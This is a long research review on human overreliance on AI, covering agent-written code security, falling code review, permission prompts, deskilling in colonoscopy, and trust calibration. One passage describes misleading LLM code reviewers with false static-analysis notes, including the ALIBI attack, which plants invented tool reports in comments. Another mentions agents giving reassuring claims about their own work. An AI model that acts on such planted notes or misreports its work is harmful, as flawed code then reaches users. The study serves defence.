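The 25.1% is not a general rate for agents, because Wu and colleagues favoured difficult vulnerabilities. Each task also came from a place where the original code had contained a flaw, so the benchmark can't show that agents are worse than human programmers. On another set of 48 tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 wrote working and secure code 86.7% of the time, according to *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026). *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the vibe-coded applications that people had put online.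 Even a large application counts if it has a single flaw, so this figure may make the applications sound less secure than they are.

Whether an agent writes secure code also depends on the code already in the project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested agents on filling in missing parts of real C and C++ projects, varying only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When it was, 91% of GPT-5.6 Sol's results were secure, compared with 42% when it was not. The average gap across five models was 35 percentage points. A team that trusts an agent because it did well on one project may therefore be wrong to trust it on the next.

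### Do people still read the code?

The experiments that asked programmers to rate the security of their own code involved AI assistants, not agents. The best evidence on agents is indirect and concerns how carefully people review code before it goes into use. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can read, comment on and approve.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Pull requests per developer roughly doubled within ten months, and by the end AI had written about 90% of them. The number of reviewers grew much more slowly. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The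 share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of changes that developers later undid, or reverted, did not rise. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reverts are a weak measure of security. Developers revert a change when they notice a problem, usually because something has stopped working. A security flaw breaks nothing until someone exploits it, which may be months later or never. Even when developers find a flaw, they may fix it and keep the rest of the change. If fewer people read the code, they will find fewer flaws, so the revert rate could stay flat or even fall while security gets worse. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss defects and incidents. A flat rate also hides growth in the total number of flaws. If 1% of changes contain a flaw, a company that makes twice as many changes will introduce twice as many flaws.

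Review seems to have declined because reviewers had too much to read, not because they placed special trust in AI. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those written with AI were no less likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests somewhat less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes, but they had also fallen to 46% for other changes.

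Reviewers in open-source projects show signs of getting used to AI agents. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared each reviewer's earlier and later decisions on agents' pull requests and found that approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. Approval of human contributors' pull requests fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habit and growing workload explain this better than a justified rise in trust alone. Approval rates can't show whether the extra approvals were mistakes, but Rabbi and Turzo (2026) provide more direct evidence of errors in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*. They examined 675 security-related pull requests by agents and found that projects had accepted many of the flawed ones.

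Reviewing code less carefully matters more when programmers use AI. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, found that AI assistants shifted their thinking about security from when they wrote code to when they reviewed it. Without careful review, nobody may have considered the code's security at all.

### Requests for permission

Agents also ask for permission to take actions such as running a command, opening a file or installing a package. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of these actions may never appear in the finished code, so a later review of the code can miss them.

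Researchers have little direct evidence on how carefully programmers read these requests. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), nobody had previously studied how developers understand and decide on individual requests as they arise. Most of the evidence comes from phones and web browsers. People pay limited attention to Android permission requests and often don't understand them. They also pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Programmers should understand a command better than most phone users understand a permission, but repetition probably makes them less attentive too.

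Usage data from Claude Code show that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of approving each step, which could be a sensible use of their attention. Or they may have grown tired of approval requests and step in only when something looks obviously wrong. These rates don't show whether users stop the actions that most need to be stopped.

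### Can a second AI do the checking?

If people can't read all the code, AI might be able to review it. Sun and colleagues found somewhat encouraging results when they asked agents to review vulnerable code the agents had just written: the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Different models also have different weaknesses. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, at least one of the six models wrote secure code on 44% of tasks, compared with 25% for the best single model, but none did on the other 56%.

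A reviewing AI can also rely too much on what it is told. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked LLMs to judge whether short C and C++ functions were vulnerable. They supplied notes in the style of a static-analysis tool, which looks for flaws in code without running it. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing. One false assurance cited a check on line 12, where there was none.

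One DeepSeek model caught 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. In a follow-up with seven other models, false assurances significantly reduced detection in four, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it because the model searched for the missing check and found it. The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Human analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial were similarly susceptible to "harmless" verdicts.

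The model could have caught most of the false assurances during the audit, but it mostly didn't check them. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

Telling the model within the audit to treat assurances as unverified seemed to work at first, but the improvement did not hold up on new code. It worked better to have the model check each claim against the code first, as a separate step, and then to include a list of the contradicted claims in the audit. This raised detection on new functions with false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model's improvement, from 78% to 84%, was not significant.

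Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves and tested only models from Chinese companies, on functions taken out of their programs. Real tools make different mistakes, and other models may accept false notes more or less often. But an attacker can also write false notes. Liu and Gao describe one such attack, ALIBI, which puts invented tool reports in a program's comments so that LLM detectors miss its flaws.

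Coding agents often describe their own work in reassuring terms, such as saying they have validated all user input. Liu and Gao did not test whether a reviewing AI accepts such claims from another agent as readily as it accepts claims from a tool. Until someone tests this, it would be safer to have the reviewer check each claim against the code before giving a verdict.

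## Why do people stop checking AI advice?

Heavy workloads are an obvious reason people stop checking AI advice, but not the only one. Security analysts have hundreds of alerts to close, and code reviewers have far more changes to read than before. But the physicians in the simulated intensive care ward saw one patient at a time, with no time pressure, and would still have let some unsafe doses go ahead. Researchers have looked for other explanations in how people divide their attention, how much time and effort a check takes, how rarely people find an error, and how an answer already on the screen affects their judgement. People who rely on AI for long enough may also lose the ability to check it.

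### Where attention goes

When an automatic system usually works, people may watch it less closely than they should. Psychologists call this complacency, and for a long time they studied it separately from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap, because both depend on how people allocate their attention.

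People became complacent when they had to divide their attention between manual tasks and an automated one. Someone in that position has to neglect something, and it is sensible to neglect the task that a machine already seems to handle. For example, a security analyst who skims the alerts that the AI has cleared has more time for the ones it has flagged.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected experts, and it occurred in teams as well as individuals. These findings fit an explanation based on attention, because expertise in a task doesn't help people who aren't paying attention to it.

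*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments that measured the effect more directly. In one, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, when software marked possible growths. In the other, physicians became worse at finding breast cancer on mammograms when they expected help from AI. The second result is more worrying, because less eye movement could simply mean a more efficient search.

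Competition for attention is a weaker explanation when people have only one thing to do. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment were only reading mammograms, and they still followed wrong suggestions. In the pathology experiment, a ten-second countdown did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often. Parasuraman and Manzey's account can cover such cases, because a person with plenty of time may still not look for evidence against the advice. But this makes the account hard to disprove, because almost any missed error can be explained afterwards as a lapse of attention.

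Eye tracking can't fully settle this, because it shows where people looked but not what they took in. On images where the AI had missed a cancer, the British breast screening readers fixated only about 6% less often than when they worked alone. That drop seems much too small to explain why they caught so many fewer of the cancers, unless they also looked in the wrong places.

### What a check is worth

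Even an attentive person has reason to skip some checks. A check pays for itself when:

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check catches the error × loss if the error goes through > cost of the check

Suppose an undetected error adds 100 minutes of work, and a check catches 80% of errors. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 minutes. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, the same check saves an average of 0.4 minutes. A check that takes two minutes therefore saves time overall at the 5% error rate but wastes time at 0.5%.

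People who check less as a tool improves are therefore not necessarily being careless. The analyst from the beginning could spend twenty minutes finding out whether an employee was really abroad. If the tool is wrong 0.5% of the time and the check catches 80% of its errors, checking is worthwhile only if a missed intrusion would do more harm than losing 5,000 minutes (about 83 hours) of work. A serious breach can easily do that much harm, but many suspicious logins would not lead to one.

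An AI's overall error rate can badly mislead people when its errors cluster in hard cases. Suppose an AI makes five errors in 1,000 cases, and four of them are among 50 unusual ones. Its overall error rate is 0.5%, but its error rate on the unusual cases is 8%.

| Cases | Number | AI errors | Error rate | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 50 | 4 | 8% | 6.4 minutes |
| Ordinary | 950 | 1 | 0.1% | 5 seconds |
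| All | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 24 seconds |

Someone who knows only the average would never do a three-minute check. Yet checking the 50 unusual cases would take 150 minutes and save 320, while checking the other 950 would take more than 47 hours and save 80 minutes. Errors in unusual cases may also be harder to spot, but even if checks caught only 40% of them, each check would save an average of 3.2 minutes, slightly more than it takes.

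This only helps people who can tell which cases are unusual for the AI, and how hard a case seems to them may not be a good guide. In the radiography study, participants working without help did better on the X-rays that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. In cybersecurity, an attacker can also deliberately make the errors cluster.

The person who checks often doesn't bear the loss from a mistake either. A doctor who checks a recommendation spends their own time, but a missed cancer harms the patient. If the checker feels only 5 of the 100 minutes lost, a check on the tool that is wrong 5% of the time is worth 12 seconds to them, although it is worth four minutes overall. Programmers are in a similar position when a flaw in their code exposes other people's data. Fear of a lawsuit can give the checker more reason to check, because they would share the loss.

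The formula also leaves out the harm a check can do, because people who check will sometimes overrule correct advice. If they do this with 1% of correct answers and lose ten minutes each time, the 24-second check is worth only 18 seconds.

The formula describes what would be sensible, but people don't decide this way, and few users know their tool's error rate or their own chance of catching a mistake. There is some indirect evidence that the effort of checking matters. The university analysts used their AI companion more once screenshots made its findings quick to verify, but their usage doesn't measure how carefully they checked those findings.

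Sánchez proposes that the effort of checking also explains why AI has helped doctors more with images, where they can quickly inspect a mark, than with written diagnoses. In randomised trials, AI raised detection in mammography and colonoscopy. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but physicians who could consult it scored little better than those who couldn't. Physicians may have gained little because they couldn't easily tell when the model was right. The trial did not test this explanation, and the result looks more like underreliance than overreliance, because the physicians would have scored higher had they followed the model more.

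### When errors are rare

The 80% catch rate in these examples will probably fall as errors become rarer. In visual search experiments, volunteers look for a target, such as a weapon in X-ray images of luggage, and researchers vary how often one appears. The volunteers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

There are two likely reasons. People stop searching sooner because nearly every search has found nothing. They also want stronger evidence before they report a target, because nearly every suspicious shape has been harmless. The second habit is partly reasonable, since it prevents many false alarms, but it also leads people to dismiss some real targets.

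Accurate AI makes targets even rarer among the cases it doesn't flag. Suppose 7 of 1,000 women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and the software marks 100 of their mammograms, including 6 of the 7 that show cancer. A radiologist who reads the 900 unmarked mammograms is looking for one cancer, so cancer is about six times rarer there than in the full set. Someone reviewing the emails that a phishing-detection agent has cleared faces the same problem.

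When AI errors become rarer, checking becomes less valuable because there are fewer errors to find and people are less likely to catch each one. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5% and, as a result, the chance of catching an error falls from 80% to 40%. A check that was worth four minutes of someone's time would then be worth 12 seconds.

It also gives another reason to think that clinicians would catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in the experiments described earlier, where wrong advice was common. It is hard to say how much smaller, because luggage searches by volunteers are very different from work on a hospital ward, and extreme doses may stand out even when they are rare.

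People may also learn less from a tool's long run of correct answers than they think. An analyst who checks 100 answers from a tool with a 0.5% error rate has a 61% chance of finding no errors. With a 2% error rate, the chance is still 13%. After 100 clean checks, the analyst can't be confident of having the better tool, even though the worse one makes four times as many mistakes. An analyst who then stops checking will also get no warning if the tool gets worse. Checks that find no errors are still useful because they help people estimate how likely the next answer is to be wrong.

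### The first answer on the screen

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, and many tools show the AI's answer first. A doctor who sees an AI risk estimate of 9% next to a patient's notes may look for reasons that support it and stop when there seem to be enough.

Anchoring is hard to distinguish from sensible use of advice. The pathologists moved nearly a third of the way towards AI estimates that were worse than their own. That could be anchoring, but a pathologist who doesn't know which estimate is better has good reason to move part of the way. A cleaner test would be to show people a number they know is meaningless and check whether their estimates still move towards it.

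People can also anchor on their own first impression. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians may have benefited so little from GPT-4 because they stuck to their initial diagnoses and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. Anchoring would then cause overreliance when the AI answers first and underreliance when the person does. The evidence loosely fits this pattern. Radiologists who saw the AI's category with the mammogram often adopted it even when it was wrong, while people who give their own estimate before seeing advice usually adjust it too little. But these studies differ in too many other ways to test this explanation.

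Language models may add to the problem because their answers are fluent and sound confident. When a person explains something clearly and confidently, it is often a sign that they know the subject, but a language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. Sánchez considers it plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested it directly. The lay readers who trusted weak GPT-3 answers about as much as doctors' answers may have been responding to the wording, but that experiment did not vary the wording while keeping the advice the same.

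People can follow bad advice even when it isn't fluently worded. In the mammogram experiment, the suggestions that misled radiologists were categories with no supporting argument.

### Losing the skill to check

People may also check less because they have become worse at it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants, where designers automate as much as they can and leave a human operator to monitor the system and take over if it fails. The operator then has to find the fault and control the process by hand, but gets little practice at either while only monitoring.

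Bainbridge illustrates the loss of skill with the task of moving a process to a new level of output. An experienced operator does this smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots in one direction and then the other. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching the machine may perform like a beginner. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, which they may not have in an emergency.

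A doctor or analyst who reviews AI advice all day could get worse at catching errors. If their chance of catching one falls from 80% to 40%, each check is worth half as much. That gives them a reason to check less, which leaves them with even less practice.

Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a loss at four endoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021. As part of a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

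The main outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI: 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The drop may have involved mostly less dangerous growths. The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods. Advanced adenomas are the kind most likely to become cancer, but they are so rare that the study could easily have missed a change.

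### Was AI the cause?

The study was observational, and other things besides the software changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for most of 2022, starting on 1 January. The centres filled the free appointments with patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The doctors may have been more hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill.

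The patients also differed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would normally mean fewer adenomas, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would normally mean more. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but patients from a waiting list may also differ in ways nobody recorded.

The results with AI give another reason for doubt. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies that used it, compared with 28.4% of colonoscopies before its introduction. If AI helps doctors find adenomas and the patients were otherwise similar, the detection rate should have risen. A busier schedule or patients with fewer adenomas would explain why detection was lower both with and without AI, although the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance.

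In randomised trials, AI raises adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of this gain may reflect doctors becoming worse at working without AI, since the doctors in those trials also used it. At the Polish centres, the detection rate was higher with AI than without it in the same months (25.3% against 22.4%), but no higher than before AI was introduced.

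Some of the drop may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The researchers mention this as a possible reason for the large falls at the better centres. The detection rate fell by 12.1 percentage points at the centre where it was initially highest, at 39.7%, and much less at the two centres where it started near 22%. It fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men.

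Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that other changes over time are unlikely to explain their result, because doctors this experienced would not change much in a few months. But that also gives reason to doubt that AI eroded their skills so quickly. A change in attention seems more likely, and the researchers suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors could recover much faster than if they had forgotten how to recognise an adenoma.

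*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), proposes the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn to others, such as exposing the hidden folds of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues see this as harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study has no data on whether the doctors became better at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń and two of his co-authors call the study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better trials.

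### The follow-up studies

Two larger studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

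| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Individually, six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often than at the start, five more often, and two about as often.

This is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp after AI runs from 24% lower to 12% higher. The lower end would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Norwegian researchers also didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, so unlike the Polish researchers, they could not have detected a loss of skill if doctors who are used to AI mainly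 overlook very small growths.

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A drop that appears only while doctors are using AI would be more like complacency than a loss of skill.

A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from a hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Doctors there also worked both with and without AI during the same period, yet their detection without it did not decline over three years. Those who started with high detection rates even improved. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

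The Japanese data also suggest a different danger, a failure of attention rather than skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, notes that doctors found significantly more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It attributes this to the software drawing attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. But the study did not randomly assign patients, so more of those with cancer may have been examined without AI. That is quite plausible, because it would be surprising if software that marks small polyps made doctors overlook half of all cancers.

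Sánchez found only the Polish study on skill loss and classed it as an early signal. The Norwegian and Japanese results weaken the case for a lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists, but a temporary drop in vigilance is still a real possibility. Colonoscopy also helps doctors keep their skills, because they still steer the camera and watch the screen throughout. A doctor who lets a language model suggest the diagnosis may give up more of the work.

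### Never acquiring the skill

The Polish doctors had decades of practice before AI arrived. Someone who trains with AI from the start may never learn to do the work without it. A before-and-after comparison cannot detect this, because a beginner has no earlier skill to lose. Researchers need to compare the unaided performance of people who trained with AI and people who trained without it.

In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that trainees who wait for the software's marks may never develop the systematic way of searching that distinguishes the best endoscopists. They also note that AI doesn't alert a doctor who withdraws the camera too quickly or leaves part of the bowel wall out of view. A trainee could therefore respond correctly to every mark and still do a poor examination.

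The limited evidence so far suggests that using AI early in training doesn't harm doctors' skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of six endoscopists, and those who had trained with AI did better on measures of quality than those who hadn't. The software may have taught them by showing them polyps they would have missed. But with only six people, one or two talented trainees could account for the whole difference. The inexperienced doctors in Norway also didn't get worse after using AI, but each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study. They also gained many months of ordinary practice during the study, which could have hidden some harm.

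Whether AI teaches a skill or replaces it probably depends on how much of the work it leaves to the learner. Software that marks a polyp still lets the trainee see and judge it. In a SOC, an AI tool may search the logs, look up the addresses and write the report before a new analyst has opened the alert. Those searches are tedious, but new analysts learn what normal network activity looks like by doing them. Without that knowledge, they will find it hard to notice when the AI's report is wrong.

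## Does the trust people report predict how far they rely on AI?

A hospital checking for overreliance on an AI tool could ask its doctors how much they trust it. Their answers would give a rough idea of how often they follow the tool, but not whether they follow it at the right times, because people who report more trust tend to accept more advice, both good and bad.

### What a trust score measures

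Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how far they agree with several statements about a system and averaging the answers. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) used five statements, such as "I believe in the system." In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), clinicians rated each recommendation from 1 to 7 on how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. People who gave a high rating on one of these questions usually gave high ratings on the others. This consistency doesn't show that people's answers match what they do, although researchers take it as a sign of a good questionnaire.

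A high trust score also doesn't show that trust is well calibrated, meaning that it matches the AI's accuracy. Suppose staff at two hospitals both rate their trust in their AI tool at 4 out of 5 on average, but one tool is right 95% of the time and the other 70%. At least one group's trust doesn't match its tool's accuracy. To find out which, researchers have to vary the AI's accuracy and see whether trust changes with it. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study of AI assistants for security analysts, uses the label "trust calibration" for a trust questionnaire score converted to a scale from 0 to 100. A rise on that scale means analysts trust the assistant more, which is an improvement only if they trusted it too little before.

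Measures of perceived safety have the same limitation. Surveys measure whether people worry about AI errors or feel comfortable with a tool, but people can feel safe using a dangerous tool, just as programmers can feel confident in insecure code.

### Do people who trust AI more follow it more?

The trust people report does predict how far they rely on AI, but often only weakly. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed research on automation and found a low average correlation between people's trust in a system and their dependence on it. When experimenters made a system more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

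Küper's team found a similarly weak link between trust and reliance among 223 dermatologists. Each classified 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, first alone and then with advice from an AI that they knew to be about 80% accurate. Trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in how much weight they gave the advice. Dermatologists who reported more trust had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they accepted more good corrections but also gave up more right answers. The paper reports that trust explained 24% of the variation in RAIR and 21% in RSR, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The larger figures look like correlations (0.24 and 0.21) that the researchers mistook for percentages.

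These dermatologists mostly relied on the AI too little. Their RAIR was 10% and their RSR was 86%. The AI was right in 19 of the 24 cases, but their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%. The scoring counted undecided answers as wrong, which lowered the doctors' accuracy. More trust might have helped them with this AI, but it would also have led them to give up some of the right answers they kept.

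*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports a much stronger link. Participants rated their trust after each decision, and the researchers compared each rating with what the person did next. Trust correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with how often people accepted the AI's help. Again, higher trust went with more overreliance and lower trust with more underreliance. The correlations are high partly because the researchers averaged the behaviour of everyone who gave the same trust rating, which removes most of the differences between individuals. They still suggest that trust in the moment matters, and that a single questionnaire may miss much of its effect.

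A correlation across a whole study can also mislead. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, trust explained about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. Yet among people who used the same version of the tool, those with more trust agreed with it less often in all three versions for which the paper gives figures. This can happen if some versions raised both trust and agreement. Trust scores could then help a designer predict which version people will follow more, but not help a manager identify the employees who rely on it most.

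People also have reasons to use an AI they don't trust. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained about AI's invented facts, shallow reasoning and poor mathematics, but still relied on it heavily, apparently because asking it was socially easier than asking a human expert.

The reverse may happen when an AI label lowers trust. Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* describes a pilot study in which people faced short dilemmas, such as how to handle a suspicious email or a request to approve a software update. They trusted identical advice less when the researchers said it came from an AI rather than a human security adviser. The university warns that people won't follow AI security tools they don't trust, but its summary gives no figures and doesn't say how often participants followed either kind of advice. For the physicians in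 *Do as AI say*, the label made no difference to how far they relied on the advice.

### Physicians who followed false labels

Vinas and colleagues tested whether physicians' opinions of an AI predict what they do with its output, and whether they notice its errors when they can see the results. They recruited 105 physicians online, with an average of 13 years' experience. Each treated 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were false, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

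They gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They later rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, averaging 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, although the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Because they believed the label, they withheld a useful drug from nearly half of the second group.

The physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average and filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI. Neither measure significantly predicted how often they gave the drug or how much they favoured the first group. These results don't rule out a modest link between trust and reliance. The study had only one question about reliability, and the physicians answered it after treating all 60 patients, so the experience may have changed their opinion.

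They may also have been responding to the labels more than to the AI. In an earlier pair of experiments by the same researchers, lay people made the same mistakes when the instructions did not say the labels came from an AI. If people tend to believe labels regardless of their source, their attitude to AI would make little difference. A group of physicians given labels from a human specialist could have tested this, but the study didn't include one.

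Following the labels also made them look accurate. The physicians gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with about 48% of the other group. Anyone who compared only the overall recovery rates would have concluded that the AI was right. To discover the error, a physician had to compare the recovery rates of treated patients in the two groups.

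In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients in each group recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 0.

This time the labels could not create a difference in overall recovery, but they did affect what the physicians could learn. On average, a physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, a small group for comparison. About 16 of the treated patients in that group recovered, and it was easy to credit the drug. In the other group, physicians left about 19 patients untreated, and about 13 of those recovered. That should have raised doubts about the drug, but most physicians still believed it worked. Vinas and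 colleagues did not measure attitudes in this experiment, so only the first experiment tests whether attitudes predict reliance.

Some deference to the AI was reasonable. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease and weren't told whether anyone had validated the AI, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Their effectiveness ratings are harder to defend, because they gave them after seeing 60 outcomes. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate bias from sensible deference, and that real doctors have much more information about each patient. But real doctors wait longer for results and rarely see such a tidy series of similar cases.

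### What happens after the AI makes a mistake

Choudhury's study is a good test of whether a drop in trust is enough to stop people accepting wrong advice. Its 68 participants were health professionals, 59 of them nurses. They read 21 cases, each with a recommendation from an AI. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it and then learned whether it was right.

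Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, by about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale, even though they gave their ratings before they saw the answer. They also accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, compared with about 84% of the right ones, so trust and behaviour moved in the same direction. But as Choudhury and colleagues conclude, lower trust in bad advice doesn't mean that people will reject it.

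Over the 21 cases, trust declined in one set and stayed roughly level in the other, although the AI was wrong equally often in both.

Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found that when reported trust falls, reliance often doesn't fall as much. The conclusion is plausible but rests on very little evidence, because only one of the six studies exposed people to AI errors and then measured their behaviour. In that experiment, trust fell modestly and reliance fell less. Most of the other studies measured attitudes or intention to use AI.

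Some clinicians overreact to AI errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which trust collapsed after a mistake even though the AI was performing as well as expected. A tool that is right 95% of the time is still wrong in one case in 20, and a doctor who abandons it after the first error loses its correct answers in the other 19.

Early experience with an AI tool may have the most influence on how far people rely on it. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people sort alerts in a simulated SOC with an AI tool that was sometimes misleading. Participants who met errors early kept checking and overruling the tool even after it improved. Those who first saw a run of correct recommendations decided faster and came to accept its advice almost automatically. Users could therefore remain reluctant to rely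 on a new security tool long after a bad first week.

But the evidence for this is thin. The paper doesn't report how many people took part or how large the effects were, and some participants were not professional analysts. It also says everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it's unclear how only some of them met errors early.

### Errors that nobody sees

A mistake can lower trust only if someone notices it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the model always argue for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, they had it disagree with every student.

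| Fifth question | Did students learn the right answers as they went? | Persuaded by a model that had been right | Persuaded by a model that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student was confidently right about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student was confidently right about | No | 38% | 48% |

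Students who learned the right answers became much more sceptical of a model that had misled them. Without that feedback, the model's record made no significant difference to how easily it persuaded them. Yet in the experiment with uncertain questions and no feedback, students said the misleading model had been wrong more often than the accurate one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Someone reading only the questionnaires would have overestimated how careful the students were.

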